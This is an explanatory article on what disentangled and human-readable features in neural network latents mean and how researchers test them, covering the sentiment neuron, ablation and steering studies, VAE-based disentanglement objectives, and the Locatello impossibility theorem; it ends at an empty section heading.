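# Disentangled and human-readable features in neural network latents: what the terms mean and how they are tested

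## What do "disentangled" and "human-readable" mean?

In a *disentangled* representation, separate parts of a neural network's internal state track separate properties of the data. A *human-readable* feature, which many papers call "interpretable", is a part of that state whose behaviour a person can describe and predict. Researchers apply both terms to image models, where the properties might include the angle of a face or the direction of the light, and to language models, where they might include the sentiment of a review. A feature can be disentangled without being human-readable, or the reverse, though the terms often appear together and are easily confused. A feature can also be both while the network barely uses it.

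### Activations, latents and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers that the next layer uses, until the last one produces the output. The list that one layer produces for one input is an *activation vector*. For example, OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Its state after any stretch of text was a list of 4,096 numbers, one for each of its units (or *neurons*). A *latent* is one coordinate of such a list, whether the list comes from a layer of the network itself or from a second network trained on that layer.

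Two coordinates are enough to show what disentangling means. Suppose a network processes one-line film reviews in which only sentiment and tense vary. Each of these is a *factor of variation*, a property that can change while the others stay fixed. Let $s$ be +1 for praise and −1 for complaint, and let $t$ be +1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. Network A stores $s$ in its first coordinate and $t$ in its second. Network B stores the same points measured against axes turned by 45 degrees, so its coordinates are

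$$u = \frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{t-s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

| Review | Network A ($s$, $t$) | Network B ($u$, $v$) |
|---|---|---|
| The film was wonderful | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| The film is wonderful | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| The film was dreadful | −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| The film is dreadful | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

Network B contains the same information about sentiment and tense as network A. Sentiment is $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ and tense is $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, so a classifier that takes a weighted sum of both coordinates does as well on B as on A. But B's coordinates are harder to interpret individually. A zero in its first latent could come from a positive review in the present tense or a negative one in the past tense. Changing "is" to "was" changes one coordinate in A but both in B. With respect to sentiment and tense, A is disentangled and B is entangled.

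B still contains a clean sentiment feature, but it doesn't lie along an axis. A *direction* is an arrow in the space of activations, which amounts to a fixed mix of the coordinates. The value along it is the sum of each coordinate multiplied by the matching entry of the arrow. In B the sentiment direction is $(1/\sqrt{2}, -1/\sqrt{2})$. Real language models seem to have a similar direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment across a range of models and tasks, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. A neuron can therefore respond to several unrelated concepts merely because their directions are at an angle to the neuron axes. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates this case from superposition, in which a layer represents more features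 than it has dimensions.

### Where the term comes from

The usual citation for "disentangling" is Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), *Representation Learning*, a review that most papers date to its journal publication in 2013. The idea is older, and they were already using the word elsewhere, but the review gave the field its standard account. In this account, data arise from several sources that interact. A photograph, for example, depends on the lights, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces, and a shadow that falls across an object can create an edge where the object has none. The pixels mix these explanatory factors together, and a good representation would separate them. The review gives reason to think this is possible, because different factors tend to change independently and only a few change from one moment to the next.

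Bengio and colleagues distinguish disentangling from *invariance*, which was the more familiar goal. An invariant feature ignores some kind of variation and so discards information. For example, *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) points out that a person's identity is irrelevant to recognising the expression in a photograph of their face, though identity may well have the larger effect on the pixels. A representation that ignores identity would suit that task but be useless for recognising people, whereas one that separates identity from expression would work for both. Since nobody knows in advance which tasks will come up, Bengio and colleagues recommend disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

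Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "disentangled". Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, give the common intuition that a change in one underlying factor of the data should change one factor in the learned representation. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) still found no consensus on a precise definition.

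In *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Bengio describes a disentangled representation as one from which a linear transformation can recover each factor, ideally using only a few elements of the representation. Network B meets the first part of this description but not the second, because its transformation needs every coordinate. This hardly matters with two coordinates, but with 4,096, finding a factor's value means weighing all of them instead of checking one number.

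Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, adopt a stricter, causal definition. A representation is disentangled if each latent has a factor that, when held fixed, keeps the latent from changing even if the other factors are forced to change. B's first latent doesn't meet this definition, no matter which factor we hold fixed. Factors can be correlated and still count as separate under this definition. For example, people might mostly use the past tense to review films they liked, but rewriting a review in the present tense would not change its sentiment.

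As for how to train a network to do this, Bengio and colleagues left the question open. The tool that later work mostly relied on is the *autoencoder*, which consists of two functions. An encoder $f$ maps an input $x$ to a code $h = f(x)$, and a decoder $g$ maps the code back to a reconstruction $g(h)$. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction error small, for instance the squared distance

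$$\sum_x \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

An autoencoder needs a constraint that stops it from simply copying its input. One classical constraint is to give the code fewer dimensions than the input, and another is to penalise codes with many non-zero entries. The variational autoencoder (usually trained on raw data such as images) and the sparse autoencoder (trained on another network's activations) both build on this scheme.

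Low reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish Network A's axes from Network B's, because a decoder that applies the inverse formulas rebuilds every review perfectly from either code. The review article makes this point more generally for the simplest case, a linear autoencoder trained with squared error. Training finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, but does not determine the axes within it, so the autoencoder's weight vectors need not be perpendicular or come in any meaningful order.

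### Three claims in one phrase

Calling part of a network "a disentangled, human-readable feature" often implies three claims, namely that the feature is distinct from the others, that a person can say what it tracks, and that the model computes with it. Some definitions combine these claims. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes full disentanglement as each neuron in a piece of the network representing a human-interpretable concept, so readability is part of disentanglement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "feature" only for representations that correspond to a human-interpretable concept, which rules out unreadable features by definition. It also says that turning a feature up or down should change the related behaviour.

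*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that "feature" sometimes means a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. It is safer to use "feature" only for the component and "concept" for the property.

A cleanly separated factor need not have a name. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016) gives the example of predicting stock prices. The best and most independent latent might blend public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and guesses about the next interest-rate rise. Using a separate latent for each of the three would be easier to read but might fit the data worse. Whitney counts a representation as interpretable if a person can predict how a change in the data would change the representation, and vice versa. The blended latent could fail that test even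 if it is cleanly separated from the other latents.

This is a thought experiment, and Whitney expects the two properties to go together in vision and hearing, where people are good at working out what generated the data. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) provides some evidence for this. It calls disentanglement and interpretability "logically separable concepts" but finds a strong relationship between measures of the two in neurons of the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the brain. There is less reason to expect this relationship in data further from everyday experience.

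Readability also depends on who is reading. Marconato and colleagues observe that a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, while the same word is gibberish to the patient. They conclude that disentanglement alone can't guarantee that a concept is interpretable, because disentanglement is defined without reference to a person.

The best-known readable neuron turned out to be a poor example of separation. When OpenAI trained a sentiment classifier on those 4,096 numbers, the classifier relied heavily on a single unit. The unit's value jumped at words like "best" and "horrendous", and overwriting it changed the sentiment of the text the network generated. OpenAI claimed that this unit held almost all of the sentiment signal.

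Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted the sentiment neuron and trained a new classifier on the remaining neurons. Accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of labelled film reviews, went from 91.76% to 91.87%. On three other datasets it fell by between half and two thirds of a percentage point. The sentiment neuron alone scored 88.52% on the treebank, and a classifier that used 100 randomly chosen neurons usually did better. So a person can interpret this neuron, but many other neurons carry the same information. The network may still use the neuron, because the experiment only tested whether a new classifier could do without it. OpenAI's overwriting experiment suggests that text generation does depend on it.

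A small driving controller provides a cleaner example of a readable feature that a network barely needs. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) describes a neuron whose response follows the vehicle's speed. The controller's task was to stay in lane without crashing, and removing the neurons that mostly tracked speed made only a marginal difference.

Researchers have also found units that a network relies on but that have no clear meaning. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) removed units from image classifiers one at a time and compared the drop in performance with each unit's *class selectivity*, which is how strongly the unit favours one class of image over the rest. The correlation was close to zero (0.095) in networks trained on handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs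 in ten classes, so the more selective units in those networks tended to matter less.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Removing a unit that matters for one class out of many barely changes the average, but selective units do matter for accuracy on specific classes. Redundancy also makes the results harder to interpret, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes, because other units can compensate for a missing one. Selectivity is also only a proxy for readability, since a unit that responds to fur on any animal is easy to describe but not selective for any one class. The original result is good evidence that networks use units without a one-class meaning, but rather weak evidence that readable units are unused.

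The claim about use is the hardest of the three to define precisely. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states that a causal claim needs, at minimum, an intervention, because observing when a feature is active doesn't establish that it contributes to anything. But interventions differ in what they test. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion from three language models, and sentiment accuracy in one of them, Qwen3-8B, fell by 37.2 percentage points. Removing random directions caused no comparable drop.

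That looks like the opposite of the sentiment-neuron result, and the set-up may be part of the reason. Here the classifier was trained on the unaltered activations and not retrained, so it couldn't learn to use the signal elsewhere. It also took its input directly from the layer that the experimenters had altered. The drop shows that the classifier needed the direction, which is a weaker finding than showing that the language model needs it.

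Steering comes closer. An experimenter changes a feature's value during the computation and observes how the output changes. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), a small push along a sentiment direction learned from labelled examples shifted one model's sentiment margin by 1.185. The largest average shift from any of 50 random directions was 0.219.

Even a successful intervention can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives an example in which one input produces the activations (2, 0, 1), another produces (0, 0, 0), and the model's output is the sum of the second and third coordinates. The first coordinate differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect the output. Changing the second would change the output, but it is zero for both inputs. Only the third accounts for the difference between their outputs.

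An experimenter might take the diagonal direction between the first two coordinates and replace the second input's value along it with the first input's. The activations would become (1, 1, 0) and the output would become 1, the same as for the first input. The intervention would appear to work, even though it left unchanged the only coordinate the model was using.

### Why people want all three

*Explaining* an output requires features that the network used, described in terms people can understand. Whitney mentions a doctor who must reason about the factors in a diagnostic model before planning a treatment, and a developer who can't debug a system without understanding what it is doing.

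*Prediction* is harder when the explanation leaves the concepts mixed. Marconato and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a picture of a red sports car "positive", and a heat map that highlights the pixels responsible. A reader can't tell from the map whether the label depends on the car, the redness or the sportiness, so the map doesn't help them predict the label of the next picture.

A lack of separation causes the most direct problems in *editing*. Raising the first latent to make Network B's text more favourable also pushes the text towards the past tense, and can turn "The film is dreadful" into "The film was wonderful".

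Researchers have to test these properties one by one in real language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For the features they examined closely, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, they checked separately whether the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active and whether changing the feature produces relevant behaviour. They acknowledge that they still have no rigorous way to evaluate whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

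## How did variational autoencoders try to separate factors, and why is data alone not enough?

Training an ordinary autoencoder does not determine which axes it uses, because a decoder can rebuild the original input equally well from Network A's latents or Network B's. In 2017 and 2018, several groups tried to constrain the choice by adding statistical penalties to a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) and training it on unlabelled images. They often got latents that people could name. But a theorem published in 2019 shows that the images alone cannot have determined those latents, so assumptions built into the method must have helped determine them.

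### The VAE objective

A VAE encodes each input $x$ as a probability distribution over latents. In the usual version the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j(x)$ for each latent $j$, and the code $z$ is a random draw from the corresponding normal distributions. The decoder maps $z$ to a distribution $p(x|z)$ over possible inputs. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the data:

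$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder gives the original input a high probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. Here it compares the code for $x$ with a fixed *prior* $p(z)$, in which the latents are independent standard normal variables. The whole expression is called the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO, because it is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model gives to the input.

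For normal distributions the penalty has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

A latent that has $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every input carries no information and adds nothing to the penalty. A latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 2.3. Carrying information increases the penalty, so training tends to keep a latent informative only if it improves the reconstruction by more than that increase. After training, researchers usually discard the noise and use the means as the representation.

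### What a larger β does

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the KL term by a constant $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

With $\beta = 1$, the $\beta$-VAE objective is the ordinary VAE objective. It comes from a constrained problem in which the network must reconstruct as well as possible while keeping the KL term below some limit, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the limit constrains the network. A larger $\beta$ leaves less room for information in the code and pushes the code towards a prior whose coordinates are independent. The hypothesis was that, if independent factors generated the data, the most efficient code under these two pressures would give each factor its own latents.

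*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) emphasizes the code's capacity, or how much information it can carry. When capacity is low, the network does best to encode whichever factor reduces the reconstruction error most. A variant called AnnealedVAE therefore starts with a tight limit on capacity and relaxes it during training, so that the network can learn the factors one at a time.

On photographs of celebrities, an ordinary VAE mixed the angle of the face with emotion and gender, whereas a β-VAE with $\beta = 250$ varied the angle separately. A β-VAE trained on pictures of chairs could draw an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that was not in the training data.

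Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement rose and then fell as $\beta$ increased. When $\beta$ was too high, the code had too little capacity and had to squeeze several factors together. Reconstructions also became blurrier, and factors that change only a few pixels could disappear. The best $\beta$ depends on the data and the network, and was 4 for simple two-dimensional shapes.

### Penalising dependence alone

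The KL term bundles together three different things, and only one of them concerns separation. To see this, let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes over the whole data set, which is the average of $q(z|x)$ over all inputs. For a single code, we can write

$$\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)} + \log\frac{\prod_j q(z_j)}{p(z)},$$

since the intermediate quantities cancel. Averaging over inputs and codes gives the split that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, used to explain β-VAE:

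$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

- $I(x;z)$ is the *mutual information* between input and code, or how much the code reveals about which input produced it.
- The middle term is the *total correlation*. Despite its name it measures every kind of dependence among the latents, and it is zero only if they are independent.
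- The last sum is the dimension-wise KL, which measures how far each latent, taken alone, departs from its prior.

If the latents are jointly normal, their total correlation depends only on their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives it as $\tfrac12(\log|\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)| - \log|\Sigma|)$. For two latents with correlation $\rho$, this equals $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$, which is 0 when they are uncorrelated and about 0.83 when $\rho = 0.9$.

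β-VAE multiplies all three terms by $\beta$, including the mutual information that good reconstruction depends on. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced the blurring to this and proposed *FactorVAE*, which keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts an extra penalty on total correlation:

$$\text{ELBO} - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

Chen and colleagues independently reached an equivalent objective and called it *β-TCVAE*. They weighted the three terms separately, experimented with all three weights, and got the best results by raising only the weight on total correlation to $\beta$. The ordinary VAE already contains one unit of that penalty, so β-TCVAE is FactorVAE with $\gamma = \beta - 1$. *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics* (2019) writes β-TCVAE in this form.

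Computing the penalty exactly takes a lot of computation because $q(z)$ depends on every input in the data set, so the two methods estimate it in different ways. Kim and Mnih shuffle each latent separately across a batch of codes, which removes any dependence between latents but keeps each latent's own distribution. They then train a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. If it assigns a code the probability $D$ of being real, the average of $\log(D/(1-D))$ over real codes approximates the total correlation. Chen and colleagues instead use a weighted formula on each batch, which requires no second network but gives a biased estimate.

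A low total correlation does not guarantee disentangling. Kim and Mnih point out that a code that ignores the input has a total correlation of zero. Even informative, independent latents can be mixtures of factors, and the β-VAE paper had already noted that principal component analysis and independent component analysis often find such mixtures. The penalty also does not measure whether a person can describe the latents. If the latents are readable, it is because the factors the method finds happen to match the ones people notice.

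### Turning one latent at a time

Researchers usually check for that alignment with a *latent traversal*. They encode an image, vary one latent over a range such as −3 to 3 while keeping the others at their encoded values, and look at the decoded images.

The standard test bed is *dSprites*, which Higgins and colleagues built for the β-VAE paper. It contains 737,280 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white images, one for every combination of three shapes (a heart, an oval and a square), 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations. The team trained a β-VAE with ten latents and $\beta = 4$ on these images. Sweeping one latent moved the shape sideways, another moved it up and down, and a third changed its size. Rotation used two latents, which seemed to store the cosine and the sine of an angle. They went through one cycle per full turn for the heart, two for the oval and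 four for the square, matching the number of times each shape looks the same during a turn. With $\beta = 1$, nearly every latent responded to at least two factors.

A traversal tests separation and readability together, because the viewer has to see that only one thing changes and be able to name it. If the picture changes, the decoder must be using the latent being varied, but this doesn't show whether other networks that take the same latents as input use it too.

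Kim and Mnih consider traversals good for spotting failures but poor for comparing methods. To compare methods fairly, someone would have to inspect traversals from many starting images, several training runs and different points during training, and the judgement would still be subjective. In 2018, though, they saw no other workable option for data whose true factors are unknown.

### Factors as symmetries

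This leaves open what counts as a factor. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposed an answer based on transformations of the world. For example, moving an object changes its position but not its colour or identity. Such transformations can be combined and undone, and they form what mathematicians call a *group*.

Take a shape with horizontal position $h$ and size $r$. Moving it by $a$ changes $(h, r)$ to $(h+a, r)$. Rescaling it about its own centre by a factor $k$ changes $(h, r)$ to $(h, kr)$. Doing both gives $(h+a, kr)$ in either order, so the full group splits into two subgroups that don't interfere with each other:

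$$G = G_{\text{move}} \times G_{\text{rescale}}.$$

A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it divides into subspaces, one for each subgroup, and each subspace changes only under its own subgroup. The code $(h, \log r)$ is disentangled because a move adds $a$ to only the first coordinate and a rescaling adds $\log k$ to only the second. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, every move and every rescaling changes both coordinates, so the code is entangled.

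The example depends on what "rescale" means. Suppose it zooms the whole picture about the point $h = 0$, so that $(h, r)$ becomes $(kh, kr)$. Moving the shape by $a$ and then zooming puts it at $kh + ka$, while zooming first puts it at $kh + a$. Because the order matters, the group no longer splits into moves and zooms. Higgins and colleagues make the same point with rotations in three dimensions, where two quarter turns about different axes give a different result if we swap their order. Therefore, no learning method can give rotations about the three axes separate subspaces under this definition.

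A subspace can have several dimensions, with any choice of axes within it. The cosine and sine latents that β-VAE learned for rotation would count as one subspace, even though neither specifies the rotation by itself. They would also meet a stricter, *linear* version of the definition, because turning the shape multiplies the pair by a rotation matrix. The code $(h, \log r)$ would not, because adding a constant isn't a linear operation.

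The definition makes "separate" precise only once someone has chosen how to decompose the symmetry group. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group can be decomposed in several ways, including some that mix position with colour. They assume that the structure of the world makes one decomposition natural and leave finding it to later work.

### The rotation argument

With nothing but unlabelled pictures, a learner cannot in general find the natural split. Two dimensions are enough to show why. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and define

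$$u = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Apart from a sign, this is the change that turned Network A into Network B. The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2}{2}\right).$$

Squaring and adding the definitions gives $u^2 + v^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, and the change of axes doesn't stretch or shrink areas. So the joint density of $u$ and $v$ is

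$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{2}\right) = \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{e^{-v^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

which means that $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normal variables too.

Now suppose that a program $g(z_1, z_2)$ draws a shape, with $z_1$ setting its position and $z_2$ its size. Since $z_1 = (u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2 = (u-v)/\sqrt2$, we can write a second program that takes $u$ and $v$ as its inputs:

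$$\tilde g(u, v) = g\left(\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}, \frac{u-v}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

Both programs draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. In the second program, raising $u$ moves the shape to the right and enlarges it, while raising $v$ moves it to the right and shrinks it. A person would find position and size more natural than $u$ and $v$, but a learner that sees only the pictures must return the same representation in both cases. If its latents are disentangled with respect to $z_1$ and $z_2$, they are therefore entangled with respect to $u$ and $v$.

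The problem remains even with infinite data, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A penalty on total correlation would not help either, because total correlation is zero for both pairs.

Independence is sometimes more informative than this. If the four film reviews in the earlier example are equally common, sentiment and tense are independent, but Network B's coordinates are not, because whenever one is non-zero, the other is zero. The total correlation is 0 for A and $\log 2$, about 0.69, for B, so a penalty on it would favour A. Independent component analysis is based on this idea, and can recover independent sources from a *linear* mixture if they are not normally distributed.

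A curved mixture removes that way out, at least for continuous factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved the following theorem. Let $z$ have $d > 1$ coordinates and a density that factorises as $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$, from the set of possible values of $z$ onto itself, such that

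1. $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and
2. $\partial f_i/\partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for all $i$ and $j$, so every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$.

The proof reduces the general case to the rotation. It passes each coordinate through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then through the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which makes it standard normal. It rotates the result with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries, then undoes the two coordinate-wise steps. The distribution is unchanged, but each new coordinate depends on all the old ones. A decoder that first applies the inverse of $f$ generates the same data from these mixed latents.

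The data and the assumption of independence are not enough to determine the factors, so the factors are not *identifiable*. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved a similar result for nonlinear independent component analysis in 1999. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction in which everything is entangled with everything else.

The theorem applies to two or more independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without independence. Each factor must have a density, which strictly rules out factors with a finite list of values. Most importantly, the theorem places no restrictions on the process that generates the data. Real processes may have structure that a method can exploit through an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, but a bias that doesn't match the data will select the wrong solution.

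### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the existing methods had suitable biases in practice. They trained six kinds of VAE: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, which penalises covariances between latents directly. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the starting weights and other random parts of training), on seven data sets, producing more than 12,000 models. All the models had the same architecture and ten latents. The data sets were dSprites, three versions of it with added colour or noise, and one set each of images of toys, cars and simple 3D scenes. Six published scores measured disentanglement against the known factors.

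As the penalty grew, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, as intended. But the total correlation of the means, which researchers use as the representation, generally rose. The two can differ because the encoder adds independent noise to each latent when sampling. This noise leaves the covariance between latents unchanged but increases their variances, which lowers their correlation. Using the means removes the noise and restores the correlation. Only the version of DIP-VAE that directly penalises covariance between the means kept their total correlation consistently low.

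On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the random seed. A poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. A single impressive traversal is therefore weak evidence for a method, because another seed might have produced entangled latents.

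Variation between runs would be tolerable if users could recognise the well-disentangled ones without labels. But none of the quantities that training already provides, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO or an estimate of total correlation, had a clear relationship with the disentanglement scores across the data sets.

Another possibility is to find good settings on a data set with known factors and transfer them. Locatello and colleagues picked the setting that scored best under one seed, then compared it with a randomly chosen model. These are the percentages of trials in which the selected setting did at least as well:

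| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%. The one strong result requires the true factors of the data set the user wants to disentangle, and a user who already had them could train on them directly.

Locatello and colleagues also tested a common argument for disentangling, that a later classifier should need fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from the representation, and measured efficiency as the accuracy after 100 examples divided by the accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably correlate with higher efficiency. On dSprites and its variants, most of the scores correlated with higher accuracy, but that may only mean that the scores partly reflect how much information a representation contains.

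This last finding is the weakest of the negative ones. Few of the models were reliably disentangled, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of a well-disentangled representation. It also covered only one kind of task, and Locatello and colleagues mention interpretability and fairness as possible benefits they did not test.

### Why VAEs sometimes find the right axes

β-VAE often found position and size rather than some rotation of them, even though the data can't determine the axes. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to the encoder. They first proved that, with a standard normal prior, rotating the latents leaves the ideal ELBO unchanged. This doesn't hold for real VAEs, because their encoder adds noise to each latent separately (its covariance matrix is *diagonal*). Researchers most likely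 adopted that restriction to make the computation easier, which is the "accident" in the title.

Their worked example has a linear decoder that maps two latents to three outputs:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x+y,\; -3x+y,\; 5x-y).$$

Noise in $x$ and $y$ with variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ causes an average squared error of $50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$, where 50 and 3 are the sums of the squared coefficients of $x$ and $y$. The KL term in effect limits the total precision, which we model by fixing $\sigma_x\sigma_y = 1$. The smallest possible error is then $2\sqrt{50 \cdot 3} \approx 24.5$, which the encoder reaches by storing $x$ much more precisely than $y$, because $x$ affects the output more.

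Rotating the latents by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged when there is no noise. With noise, the error becomes $30.5\sigma_x^2 + 22.5\sigma_y^2$, and its minimum is about 52.4. Both latents now affect the error about equally, so storing one more precisely than the other helps little. Training therefore favors the unrotated axes, even though the objective has no term for factors.

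For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that the noise favours decoders in which small changes to different latents change the output in perpendicular directions. This resembles principal component analysis done separately around each input. As a check, they let the encoder use a full covariance matrix instead of a diagonal one. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. The scores varied a lot between runs, but they also changed in the predicted direction on the two synthetic data sets.

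This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the diagonal encoder is the kind of inductive bias that the theorem shows is necessary. The bias works only on suitable data, since it separates directions by how much they affect the pixels. If two factors have equal and perpendicular effects on the output of a linear decoder, every rotation of them gives the same error, so the bias cannot separate them.

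### Extra information that fixes the axes

Another response is to give the learner more information than unrelated images provide. In the two-dimensional example, several kinds of information would rule out $u$ and $v$.

With paired examples, we know that two pictures differ in exactly one factor, but we don't need to know which one. Suppose it is size. Then $z_2$ changes by $\delta$ and $z_1$ stays the same. In the rotated description, $u$ changes by $\delta/\sqrt2$ and $v$ by $-\delta/\sqrt2$. Both coordinates change, so $u$ and $v$ can't be the factors.

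An auxiliary label can help even if it doesn't name a factor, such as a label recording which camera took each picture. Suppose that in one camera's pictures, position has a variance of 4, size has a variance of 1, and the two are still independent. The covariance of $u$ and $v$ within that group is then $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, so requiring the latents to be independent within every group would rule out $u$ and $v$.

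*Temporal structure.* Suppose that in a video, position has a correlation of $a$ between consecutive frames and size has a correlation of $b$. If the two factors develop independently, the covariance between $u$ in one frame and $v$ in the next is $(a-b)/2$. So if one factor changes faster than the other, the rotated coordinates help predict each other over time, which distinguishes them from the original factors. If both factors change at the same rate, the covariance is zero and we can't distinguish the two pairs this way.

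These calculations exclude only one rotation. A proof of identifiability must also exclude every other mixture, including the curved ones in the theorem, which takes stronger assumptions about how the factors vary. Locatello and colleagues describe a recent shift in this direction in nonlinear independent component analysis, from unrelated samples to grouped or time-dependent ones. They had earlier singled out temporal structure as especially promising because of identifiability results that Hyvärinen and Morioka published in 2016.

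Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could also discover natural factors by acting on the world and observing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes the stronger claim, in its title, that such interaction is necessary for symmetry-based disentanglement. A working method took longer to develop, and *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) found no practical one in earlier work.

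### What became of the negative findings

The larger version of the 2019 study, which covered over 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven scores, came to much the same conclusions. Its wording on usefulness is slightly more cautious: better disentanglement does not *necessarily* mean later tasks need fewer examples.

By then, some studies had also found disentanglement useful for fairness, for abstract visual reasoning and on data from real robots. Locatello and colleagues cite four such papers in their 2020 commentary. Locatello co-authored three of them, so much of this evidence came from critics of the earlier claims. These findings don't overturn the 2019 result, which concerned how many examples a classifier needs to predict the factors.

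Choosing a good model without labels was harder. The commentary mentions a heuristic by Duan and colleagues (2019) that selects models by their stability, but still lists the problem as open. It recommends using a few labels where possible, or weaker supervision such as grouped pictures.

Researchers kept using VAEs after the impossibility proof. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges the proof and still describes most of the successful unsupervised methods as VAE-based. The theorem allows such successes, but it means that anyone who reports one has to explain which assumption determined the axes.

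## How is disentanglement scored when the true factors are known?

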